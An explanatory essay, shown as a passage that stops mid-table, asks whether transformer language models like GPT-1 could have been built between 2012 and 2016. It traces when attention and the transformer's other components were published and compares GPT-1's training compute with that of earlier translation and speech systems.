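# Could transformer language models have been built years before 2018?

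## What does it mean to say that GPT could have been built earlier?

GPT-1 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text given what came before. OpenAI released it in June 2018, followed by GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and the series later led to the chatbot ChatGPT. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer, a type of neural network, was only a year old when GPT-1 appeared. But attention, the computation it is based on, was almost four years old, and training GPT-1 took no more than a month on a single machine with eight processors.

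Whether someone could have built GPT-1 years earlier, say between 2012 and 2016, also matters today. If hardware was good enough for a method this useful years before anyone used it, today's hardware may be good enough for other such methods that nobody uses yet, and AI systems could improve sharply without new machines. How far the history supports that worry depends on what "could" means and on a few facts about how these models work.

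### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives a high probability to "mat" or "floor" and almost none to "of". Training needs no human labels, because the right answer is the token that came next in the text.

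The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to give the true next token slightly more probability. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it is higher when the model gave the true token a lower probability. Researchers often convert the loss into a perplexity, which is easier to picture. GPT-1 reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its training corpus, which means that, on average, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

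Before the transformer, researchers usually used recurrent networks for this job. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the memory keeps and drops, so that information survives longer. It still has to fit everything that matters from the earlier text into that memory. It also cannot process the 500th token until it has finished the 499th, which wastes processors designed to do thousands of calculations at once.

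Attention lets a network draw on any earlier position in a text, weighted by learned relevance. To work out who "she" refers to, the network can put most of the weight on a name forty words back, without relying on a recurrent memory to have preserved it. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks. The transformer uses attention without recurrence, so during training it can process every position in a passage at the same time.

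### GPT-1 and its successors

A GPT-style model is a transformer trained to predict the next token on a large, general body of text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe the original two-stage recipe in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*.

In the first stage, pre-training, they trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books for their long stretches of unbroken prose. Another available dataset was about the same size, but its makers had shuffled the sentences, which destroyed the connections between them. They trained the model on batches of 64 passages, each 512 tokens long, and went through the whole collection 100 times.

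In the second stage, fine-tuning, they trained the pre-trained network further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task, and repeated this separately for each task. They hardly changed the network's architecture, adding one output layer, and rewrote each task as a single string of tokens. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, the network was given the first sentence, a separator, and the second sentence. Three passes over the labelled examples were enough in most cases.

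The fine-tuned models beat the best published results on 9 of 12 datasets. On a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. The models fell short on other datasets, such as RTE, a small dataset for the sentence-pair task just described, where GPT-1 scored 56.0% and an older system scored 61.7%. When Radford and colleagues trained the same transformer on the labelled tasks without pre-training, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9, so a large part of GPT-1's performance came from pre-training on the books.

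When OpenAI announced GPT-1, it traced the model's two-stage training method to earlier work that had pre-trained an LSTM and then fine-tuned it to classify documents. OpenAI replaced the LSTM with a transformer and showed that the method worked on a much wider range of tasks. The question of whether GPT-1 could have been built earlier is therefore about whether its parts, which date from different times, could have been combined sooner.

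The usual figure for GPT-1's size, 117 million parameters, is about right. The GPT-1 paper gives no total, but multiplying out the dimensions it reports gives about 85 million parameters in the 12 layers and 31 million in the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, or 116 million in all. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), lists a 117-million-parameter model and describes it as equivalent to the original GPT. OpenAI later said, in a note that DagsHub reproduces, that its published counts for the GPT-2 models were wrong and that this one had 124 million. That correction doesn't apply to GPT-1, which had a smaller vocabulary.

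GPT-2 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-1. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, more than ten times the parameters and data of GPT-1. It could also attempt tasks without fine-tuning, which GPT-1 had done only to a limited degree. For example, when the word "very" was added after a film review, GPT-1 could classify the review correctly about 80% of the time, based on whether it gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. GPT-2 could answer questions about a passage well enough to match or beat three of four baseline systems, without using the test's more than 127,000 training examples. Its scores on many other tasks were still poor.

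GPT-3, in 2020, was another hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, placed worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text in front of the model and let it continue the pattern, without changing any of its parameters. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. The 71.2% beat models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose and tested under the same conditions. Most people now associate the name GPT with this ability to do a task from instructions or examples in the text, but GPT-1 had very little of it. A laboratory that built GPT-1 in 2014 would have had a good general-purpose starting point for language tasks, but not a chatbot.

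### How to count training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Because these totals are large, researchers often use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

A simple rule gives a good estimate for a transformer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

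The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. It then works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to study how loss falls as models grow, and it is still the usual convention, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

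The smallest model in the GPT-3 family has 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × 125 million × 300 billion = 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP, or 2.6 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-1 is 0.96 petaflop/s-days. The full GPT-3 took 3,640, nearly 4,000 times as much, so a machine that could have trained GPT-1 in 2014 might have been far too slow for GPT-3.

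In the rule, "tokens" means tokens processed, so if a model goes through the same books 100 times, their tokens count 100 times. The rule also ignores the work of comparing positions with one another in attention. GPT-1 used short passages, so this omission comes to only about 6% of the work in the layers, calculated from the model's dimensions with the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give. Leaving the token and position tables out of the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues do, has a larger effect, lowering the estimate by more than a quarter for a model as small as GPT-1.

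### Three meanings of "could"

In its weakest sense, the claim that GPT-1 could have existed in 2014 means only that the hardware of that year could have trained it if researchers had been given the complete design. We can call this the hardware sense.

In the hardware sense, the date when GPT became possible can be pushed back a long way. The blogger dynomight estimates that training GPT-2, GPT-1's larger successor, took roughly 10^21 FLOP. Dividing that by the theoretical peak speed of BlueGene/L, the American nuclear-weapons supercomputer that was the world's fastest in 2005, gives a training time of about 41 days. At a third of peak, the share that OpenAI assumed for GPT-1, it would be more like four months, which is still not absurd. But BlueGene/L cost $290 million, so a claim in the hardware sense means little without a budget. The Decoder's headline *GPT-4 could have been trained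 on 2012 GPUs* uses "could" in this sense, and the article describes a simulator that estimates a far higher cost for training on older hardware. The headline therefore doesn't imply that anyone was close to being able to train GPT-4 in 2012.

A more demanding claim, in the discovery sense, is that researchers could have found the design themselves using only the papers and tools that were public at the time. Hindsight is the main hazard in judging this claim. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, by the essayist Gwern, sketches a route to the transformer that starts from counts of which words follow which, with each step fixing an obvious fault in the one before. Counts fail on word combinations that never occurred in the data, so the next step gives similar words similar numerical representations. A fixed window of a few words is too short, so another step slides a pattern detector along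 the text. Signals still take too many layers to travel from one end of a passage to the other, so a further step connects every position directly to every other.

Gwern acknowledges that this history, which makes the transformer sound inevitable, is imaginary, and that the real transformer came out of "a huge amount of trial-and-error". He also says the step to attention is the hardest to motivate, even in retrospect. One of the stepping stones, a network called MLP-Mixer, dates from 2021, four years after the transformer. The sketch is good evidence that a student today can understand the design as a series of sensible fixes, but weak evidence about what a researcher in 2014 could have done. That depends on which ingredients were public by then and how large a conceptual step remained.

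The most demanding claim is that somebody was likely to build it. This requires a team that not only could have found the design but also had a reason to devote months of work and computing to it rather than to the many other things that looked promising. A thought experiment by dynomight isolates the point. Civilisation collapses, and after a thousand years people rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember only one fact about language models, that 10^21 FLOP of training on a great deal of text produces a useful text generator. dynomight thinks they would not wait for the computers of 2018, but calls the matter debatable. They have the same machines as the real 2005 and no design, so their only advantage is knowing that the attempt is worth making. If dynomight is right, that knowledge alone might lead people to build a language model years earlier.

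These senses are easy to confuse. Even if the processors of 2014 could have trained GPT-1, it is possible that no one could have come up with it then, or that someone could have but would not have bothered.

### Two readings of the delay

There are two broad explanations of why GPT-style models arrived when they did. The idea-limited explanation is that they came late because nobody had thought of the right design or recipe. The compute-limited explanation is that they came once computing power was cheap enough for researchers to find them and for the results to be worth the effort.

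The compute-limited reading can be true even if 2014 hardware could have trained GPT-1. Training a finished design takes one successful run, but finding the design takes many, and the failed runs use compute too. dynomight describes a loop in which cheaper computing let people try models that needed more compute, the results attracted more people and money, and more ideas followed. On this account, the ideas are essential, but hardware determines how quickly people find them.

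The two readings imply different outcomes if a good laboratory had received the GPT-1 paper in 2013. If ideas were the limit, GPT-style models would have arrived years early. If compute was the limit, the laboratory would have got an expensive result of modest use, and the field would have continued much as before. The readings also differ on what would have happened if the laboratory had received the processors of 2018 without the paper. Little would have happened in language modelling for some time if ideas were the limit, whereas if compute was, researchers would have found the transformer, or something as good, much earlier than they did. One reading may be right about the architecture and the other about the decision to pre-train a large model on thousands of books.

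The main dates are these:

- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton train AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success starts the boom in deep learning. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* recounts, they use two graphics processors for five or six days. Sutskever is later one of the four authors of the GPT-1 paper.
- September 2014: Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio publish attention, as an addition to a recurrent network for translation.
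- June 2017: a team made up mostly of Google researchers publishes the transformer, also for translation.
- June 2018: OpenAI releases GPT-1.

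## Which parts of the transformer were already known by 2016?

The transformer appeared in June 2017 and consisted mostly of parts that other people had already published. How early someone could have invented it depends on when those parts became public and how much was left to invent. The most important part is attention, which was introduced in 2014 to fix a weakness in translation systems.

### Attention in 2014

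The neural translation systems of early 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A decoder produced the translation from that vector, one word at a time. These systems translated long sentences poorly, because the vector was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for every source word and let the decoder draw on all of them. Before each word of the translation, their network goes through three steps:

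1. It scores every source word. A small neural network takes the decoder's current state and one source word's vector, and outputs a number for how well they match.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The weights are then all positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each source word's vector by its weight and adds up the results. The decoder uses this sum to choose the next word.

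The scoring network is trained together with the rest of the system, so nobody has to label which French word goes with which English one. In one example, the system translates "the man" as "l'homme". Whether "the" becomes "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depends on the next word, and the network put weight on both "the" and "man".

On English-to-French translation, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75 with the same data and training procedure. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.) Attention also eliminated the steep drop in quality that otherwise occurred as sentences got longer, even for sentences of 50 words or more.

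This system was still recurrent, though. To score the source words for the tenth word of a translation, it needed the decoder's state after the ninth, so the steps had to run one after another.

### The transformer's formula, worked by hand

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed that dependence. Their formula for attention is:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

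Each token in the text starts as a vector. The network multiplies this vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. Roughly, the query represents what information to look for in the rest of the text, the key represents what other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value is the information the token passes along. Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the number of entries in each query and key.

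Take the three tokens "Anna said she", with invented vectors of two numbers each. In a real model, training determines these numbers.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| said | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| she | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of the query for "she" with the key for "Anna" is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. It is 0 with the key for "said" and 1 with the key for "she".

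Dividing by √2, about 1.41, gives 1.41, 0 and 0.71. The softmax then raises e to these powers, which gives 4.11, 1 and 2.03, and divides by their total of 7.14. The weights are 0.58 on "Anna", 0.14 on "said" and 0.28 on "she". The output for "she" is the weighted sum of the values:

0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1) = (0.86, 0.42)

The row for "said" needs a mask. Its dot products are 2, 1 and 2, but the last is with "she", the later word that the network has to predict at this point during training. The mask replaces that score with minus infinity, and since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, "she" gets no weight. The remaining values, 4.11 and 2.03, give weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Without the mask, "she" would have received 40% of the weight. "Anna" has nothing before it, so all its weight goes to itself.

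| Token | Weight on "Anna" | Weight on "said" | Weight on "she" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| said | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | (0.67, 0.33) |
| she | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.86, 0.42) |

No row depends on the output of another row, so a processor can calculate all of them at once. But the model compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many dot products.

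Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. With the 64 entries that Vaswani and colleagues used, typical scores would be around 8 or −8. The softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes to the parameters would hardly change the result, so learning would be slow. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings typical scores to about 1 or −1.

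### From translation to self-attention

In the example, the tokens draw on other tokens in the same text, which is why researchers call this self-attention. The attention introduced in 2014 connected a translation to its source text. Three papers from 2015 and 2016 describe most of the steps from that version to self-attention.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that answers questions about short stories. It stores each sentence of the story as two vectors, one for matching and one for content, like a transformer's keys and values. It takes the dot product of the question vector with every matching vector, applies a softmax, and uses the results as weights to sum the content vectors. It then adds this sum to the question vector and searches the memory again with the result, repeating the process several times. A learned vector for each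 position encodes the order of events.

"End-To-End Memory Networks", published in 2015, included a language model that predicted the next word using dot-product attention over the preceding words. Each memory slot held one of those words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words, the best version reached a perplexity of 111, slightly better than the 115 of a tuned LSTM of similar size.

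One important difference from a transformer was that the network updated only a single vector, the query, and left the stored words as they were. In the example, it calculated only the last row of the table. A transformer calculates a new vector for every token, and the next layer uses those new vectors, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" before any later token uses it. Calculating every vector also makes training far more efficient, because the transformer learns from a prediction at every position in the passage instead of one per pass.

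The memory network was also hard to train. On the question tasks, results varied so much with the random starting values that Sukhbaatar and colleagues repeated each run 10 times and kept the best. On the larger of their two language datasets they had time for only one run.

*Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata, January 2016) added attention inside an LSTM. The network kept a separate memory for each earlier token, instead of a single one, and used attention to combine them at each step. With three layers, it reached a perplexity of 102 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 115 for a plain three-layer LSTM of the same width. Every token drew on every earlier token in the same text, as in a transformer. But the attention scores at each step depended on the attention result from the step before, so the network had to process tokens one at a time, like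 any other LSTM.

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues dropped recurrence altogether in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (June 2016). Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They argued that this often needs no deep analysis. Given a sentence about Bob being unable to sleep because of thunder and lightning, a system can reject "It is sunny outside" just by matching "sunny" with "thunder and lightning". Their network uses dot-product attention to pair up words in the two sentences, compares the pairs, and adds up the results. With 382,000 parameters, it matched the 86.3% accuracy of the system by Cheng and colleagues, which had 3.4 million.

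An optional extra step raised accuracy to 86.8%. Before the network compared the two sentences, each word attended to the other words in its own sentence, with a learned adjustment for how far apart they were. This is self-attention without recurrence, and it can run on all words at once. But the classifier was small and had only one self-attention layer, which added up the original word vectors rather than separate values. The same function produced both sides of each dot product, so apart from the distance adjustment, the score between "she" and "Anna" was the same in both directions. The network also made mistakes about word order. Given a sentence in which horses pulled a carriage, it wrongly accepted that the horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog.

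Jakob Uszkoreit of Google co-wrote "A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference" (2016) with three others. A footnote in the transformer paper credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention and starting the effort to test the idea. The 2016 paper is therefore a direct ancestor of the transformer, and it was public a year earlier.

### The supporting parts

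A deep stack of attention layers also needs help to train well. Most of that help came from work on other problems.

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters during training, in December 2014. Adam sets a separate step size for each parameter, using running averages computed from that parameter's past gradients. It improved on methods that could already do this. Bahdanau and colleagues had trained their translator with Adadelta, a 2012 method that also adapts each parameter's step size.

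Subword tokens came in August 2015, when Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch adapted a 1994 data-compression method to translation. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Before that, networks with word vocabularies had no tokens for rare words. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the 30,000 most frequent words in each language and replaced all others with an "unknown" marker. Their system scored 26.75 on the full test set but 34.16 on sentences without unknown words.

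Residual connections, in the form the transformer uses, come from a December 2015 image-recognition paper by Kaiming He and three colleagues. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input, which helps the training signal pass through a deep network. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter post by akmaier, traces the idea back through Highway Networks in May 2015 and the LSTM to Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis. The memory networks of 2015 similarly added each search result to the query.

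Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published layer normalisation in July 2016. It rescales the numbers in each token's vector to a standard average and spread, so that they don't grow or shrink out of control as they pass through the layers. Batch normalisation, a related method from 2015, averages across a batch of training examples, which is awkward for texts of different lengths.

### Was the transformer invented in 1991?

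Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the LSTM with Hochreiter, traces the first kind of transformer to a technical report from March 1991. He makes this claim in a June 2026 essay, which akmaier summarises. The report introduced what he now calls fast weight programmers, in which a "slow" network reads the input and continually rewrites the weights of a second, "fast" network. The slow network's own weights stay fixed after training.

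The claim has solid mathematics behind it. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, start from the transformer's formula and delete the softmax. What remains for token i is a sum over the tokens j up to that point:

outputᵢ = Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · qᵢ) = (Σ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qᵢ

The bracket on the right is a single matrix that does not contain the query, and each new token adds its own vⱼkⱼᵀ to it. The 1991 network updated its fast weights by the same kind of addition.

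The example shows that the two sides agree. Without the softmax and the division by √2, the scores for "she" are 2, 0 and 1, so the output is 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1). Adding up the three matrices instead gives a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and multiplying it by the query (1, 0) also gives (3, 1). A network that works this way can discard the individual keys and values and keep only the matrix. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a 2025 review, therefore calls the basic 1991 design an "unnormalized linear transformer".

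The softmax matters because it lets the network single out one token. If the query for "she" were ten times as large, the weight on "Anna" would rise from 58% to 99.9%. Without the softmax, the output would go from (3, 1) to (30, 10), which is the same mixture at ten times the size. A matrix of fixed size also has limited capacity. Schlag and colleagues show that with keys of d entries, it can hold at most d associations before they start to interfere, which means two in the example. A standard transformer stores every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text.

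Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, describe linear transformers as equivalent to processors that resemble recurrent networks and have a fixed-size state. Linear transformers therefore bring back the fixed-size state that attention was meant to remove, but they are faster because their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

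There are also smaller differences between Schmidhuber's 1991 network and the transformer. The 1991 equations have no separate query, and the network applied its fast weights directly to the input. akmaier argues that the 2017 paper combined attention with several heads, position information, normalisation and a training recipe suited to modern hardware, and made the combination work on real text. Schmidhuber notes that computing was millions of times more expensive in 1991.

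Schmidhuber has a good case for credit on one central operation in the transformer. His 1991 report matters less to the question of how early somebody could have built GPT-1, because few people seem to have seen a route from it to a language model. Schlag and colleagues mention a 2016 paper that linked fast weights to attention, and the derivation for linear transformers came only in 2020 and 2021. A researcher in 2012 could have read the report, but would have had no obvious reason to think that it was crucial to modelling language.

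### What Vaswani and colleagues added

The biggest change in 2017 was to build a whole text-generating network out of self-attention. Other groups were also trying to get rid of recurrence. ByteNet (October 2016) and ConvS2S (May 2017) used convolutions, the sliding pattern detectors in Gwern's sketch. These networks could process all positions of a training text in parallel, but they needed more steps to connect words that were further apart, whereas self-attention connects any two words in one step.

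A transformer layer applies attention, then passes each token's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. Each step has a residual connection and layer normalisation. The original translation model had six such layers in its encoder and six in its decoder, and only the decoder used the mask. GPT-1 kept only the decoder, since it had no source sentence to translate.

Three details of the attention were new, and the contributions footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" credits Noam Shazeer with all of them. The first is dividing the attention scores by √d. The second is multi-head attention, which replaces one large attention calculation with eight small ones that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A single head gives each token only one set of weights for combining information, whereas separate heads can follow different kinds of connection with about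 the same total computation. The third is marking positions with sine and cosine waves.

Vaswani and colleagues tested some of the choices by changing them one at a time and measuring English-to-German translation:

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model: six layers, eight heads | 25.8 |
| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 25.7 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
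| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |

(Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't simply memorise the examples.)

"Attention Is All You Need" reports nearly the same results with learned position vectors as with sine waves, and GPT-1 used learned vectors like those in the earlier memory networks. Using one attention head instead of several lowered the translation score by 0.9 BLEU points. Removing dropout or most of the layers lowered it more, but dropout was already an old technique by 2017. This suggests that someone who combined only the published parts in 2016 would have built a usable but slightly worse transformer.

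That conclusion needs some caution, because each test changed one thing in a design that was already well tuned. The table has no entry for removing the residual connections, the layer normalisation or the division by √d. It also doesn't show how many attempts came before the base model. According to the footnote, Niki Parmar alone tried "countless model variants". The learning rate rose steadily for the first 4,000 training steps and then fell, a schedule that is hard to guess in advance. A first attempt in 2016 with the right parts but the wrong settings could have performed so badly that its builders dropped the idea.

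### Which step was the hardest?

In Gwern's imaginary history of the transformer, the step he finds hardest to motivate is the move to queries, keys and values.

Before reaching self-attention, Gwern's student has a network that mixes information from all positions with weights that are fixed after training. The student then lets the weights depend on the tokens themselves, but only within a small neighbourhood. The next step is self-attention, where each token's mixing weights cover the whole text and depend on how well pairs of tokens match. Gwern thinks few students would take this step directly. He suggests first trying "hard" attention, where a token selects just one other token, and then asking why the rest shouldn't contribute too. After self-attention, the rest is fairly easy. The student adds position vectors because attention alone treats a text as an unordered set, uses several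 heads because they work better than one, and chooses the normalisation by testing what trains best.

Researchers took this step early and by another route. Translators already thought about which source word goes with which target word, so a network that weighs source words was a natural thing to try in 2014. In 2015, question answering made it just as natural to look something up in a memory, matching on one vector and returning another. The hardest idea in Gwern's sequence was therefore in print by the end of 2015. The remaining steps were to apply attention to the text itself, remove the recurrent network, and stack the result in layers. These steps are easy to describe, but it was harder to believe in advance that they would work, because recurrent networks were the standard tool for language in 2016 and nearly all published work on attention added it to a recurrent network.

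### When every part was in print

| Part | Public by | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 2012 | Other ways to limit overfitting |
| Softmax attention | September 2014 | One fixed-length vector per sentence |
| Adam | December 2014 | Adadelta and similar rules |
| Separate keys and values, learned positions | 2015 | Order carried by recurrence |
| Subword tokens | August 2015 | Whole words, with a marker for rare ones |
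| Residual connections | December 2015 | Highway Networks, LSTM memory |
| Attention within one text | January 2016 | LSTM memory alone |
| Self-attention without recurrence | June 2016 | Attention inside an LSTM |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | Batch normalisation |
| √d scaling, several heads, the full stack | June 2017 | |

By July 2016, every component except the one in the last row had been published. The original transformer also uses the same set of vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. That idea came from a paper published in August 2016, although the memory networks had already done something similar. Either way, the finished design appeared less than a year after the last component, so the transformer was hardly late if judged only by when its components became available.

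A good laboratory trying to build a transformer at the end of 2014 would have had to work out some of the parts itself. It already had attention, Adam and dropout, and it could have made do with whole words instead of subword tokens. But it would still have had to think of using attention within a single text, realise that recurrence was unnecessary, supply position information some other way, and find something like residual connections and normalisation to make a deep stack trainable. Different groups published solutions to all of these problems over the next 19 months, mostly while working on something else, so each was achievable. But it would have been remarkable for one team to find them all in 2015, with no sign that they belonged together.

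Someone building a transformer language model in 2012 would also have had to invent attention, with much less to prompt the idea. Language models with learned word vectors had existed since 2003, and the fast-weight reports were two decades old. But apart from an isolated attempt in 1997, encoder-decoder translation networks date from 2013 and 2014, so researchers in 2012 had not yet encountered the trouble with long sentences that led Bahdanau and colleagues to attention.

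## Was there enough computing power between 2012 and 2016?

By July 2016 nearly every part of the transformer had been published, but a laboratory also needed enough processors to train one. GPT-1 did not need many by the standards of the time. OpenAI trained it with 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP. By OpenAI's estimates, that is about twice what Google researchers used for a translation system in 2014, and a little over half of what Google used for a single translation model in 2016.

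These totals are rough, and the 2014 figure covers five networks rather than one. The totals also don't show whether the processors of the time had enough memory for GPT-1, or whether dozens of them could have been used together to train it.

### Estimating the compute of an old training run

Papers from these years seldom state how many operations a training run took, so later researchers have to reconstruct the number. For *AI and Compute* (2018), a survey of well-known training runs, OpenAI used two methods. If a paper described the network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise it started from the hardware:

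compute = number of processors × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that a training run achieves. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs), which nearly all of these laboratories used. For AlexNet, counting operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gives 0.0058. The two methods don't always agree that closely, and OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

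OpenAI used the hardware method for GPT-1: 8 GPUs × 30 days × 12 teraflop/s × 0.33. (A teraflop/s is 10^12 operations per second, a thousandth of a petaflop/s.) OpenAI calls the card a "P600", but 12 teraflop/s fits Nvidia's much larger P6000, so "P600" is probably a typo.

The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives an independent check, because it uses the sizes of the model and the text instead of the hardware. OpenAI put the book collection at about 5 gigabytes. At roughly four or five bytes per token, that is 1 to 1.25 billion tokens, or 100 to 125 billion over 100 passes. With 116 million parameters, the rule gives 7.0 × 10^19 to 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP, a range that includes OpenAI's figure of 8.3 × 10^19. The check also suggests that GPT-1's processors did run at about a third of their peak speed.

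### The translation systems of 2014 and 2016

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) trained models to translate English into French, using one LSTM as the encoder and another as the decoder, without attention. Each model had 384 million parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-1, and took about ten days to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

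*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* got its best result from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. One model scored 30.59 BLEU, and five together scored 34.81. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of training costs, lists 465 teraflop/s-days for the ensemble, or about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. *AI and Compute* lists 85 to 93 teraflop/s-days for the same paper because that figure covers one model instead of five.

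The ensemble therefore makes 2014 look closer to GPT-1 than it was. Its five models could train on five unconnected machines, or one after another on the same machine. GPT-1 was a single network that needed about ten times as much compute as one of the 2014 models, all in one run.

Even the figure for one model is probably too high as a count of operations. OpenAI multiplied nearly all of the model's parameters by every word, but 240 million of them sit in tables of word vectors, where the network looks up a row and multiplies nothing. An English word passes through the 32 million parameters of the encoder. A French word passes through the decoder's 32 million and another 80 million that score the possible next words. Counted this way, 7.5 passes through 304 million English and 348 million French words take about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.025 petaflop/s-days. (OpenAI's own printed inputs multiply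 out to 0.13, not to the 0.085 it reports.)

The lower count implies that the LSTMs ran at about 9% of the GPUs' peak speed, if the cards were Nvidia K20s, as OpenAI assumed. So 465 teraflop/s-days is the computation those GPUs could have done at 33% utilisation, rather than what the LSTMs did. It is still the more relevant number for judging whether Google had enough machine time for GPT-1, because a transformer can keep a GPU much busier than an LSTM can.

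The estimates for Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, disagree by far more. *AI and Compute* gives 79 petaflop/s-days, while OpenAI's later list gives 1.62. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) also uses the lower figure, expressed as 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That figure comes from Vaswani and colleagues' comparison of their transformer with GNMT.

Most of the gap arises because the two numbers describe different models. The lower number is for a research model trained on a public English–French dataset, and OpenAI's higher number is for the version in Google's translation product. OpenAI started from 96 K80 cards running for nine days, or 2.4 petaflop/s-days. The product's training data was 100 to 1,000 times larger, but Google went through it once instead of ten times, so training took 10 to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI multiplied by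 about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. With that much computation, the same 96 cards would have needed more than nine months, so either Google used many more cards or the estimate is too high. The research figure is therefore safer to compare with GPT-1.

A Google team used 1.7 times GPT-1's compute to train one language network almost two years before GPT-1 appeared. This is a fairer comparison than the 2014 ensemble because it covers a single model. Google also trained a GNMT ensemble, which Vaswani and colleagues estimated took 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 13 times as much compute as GPT-1.

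### GPT-1 on the machines of the time

OpenAI's hardware figures also show how long GPT-1 would have taken to train on machines that laboratories already had. The last column of this table assumes 33% utilisation throughout.

| Training run | Hardware | Petaflop/s-days | Time to train GPT-1 on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 GTX 580s | 0.006 | 2.5 years |
| One translation LSTM, 2014 | 8 K20s | 0.09 | 3.5 months |
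| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition), 2015 | 16 Titan Xs | 0.25–0.30 | 1 month |
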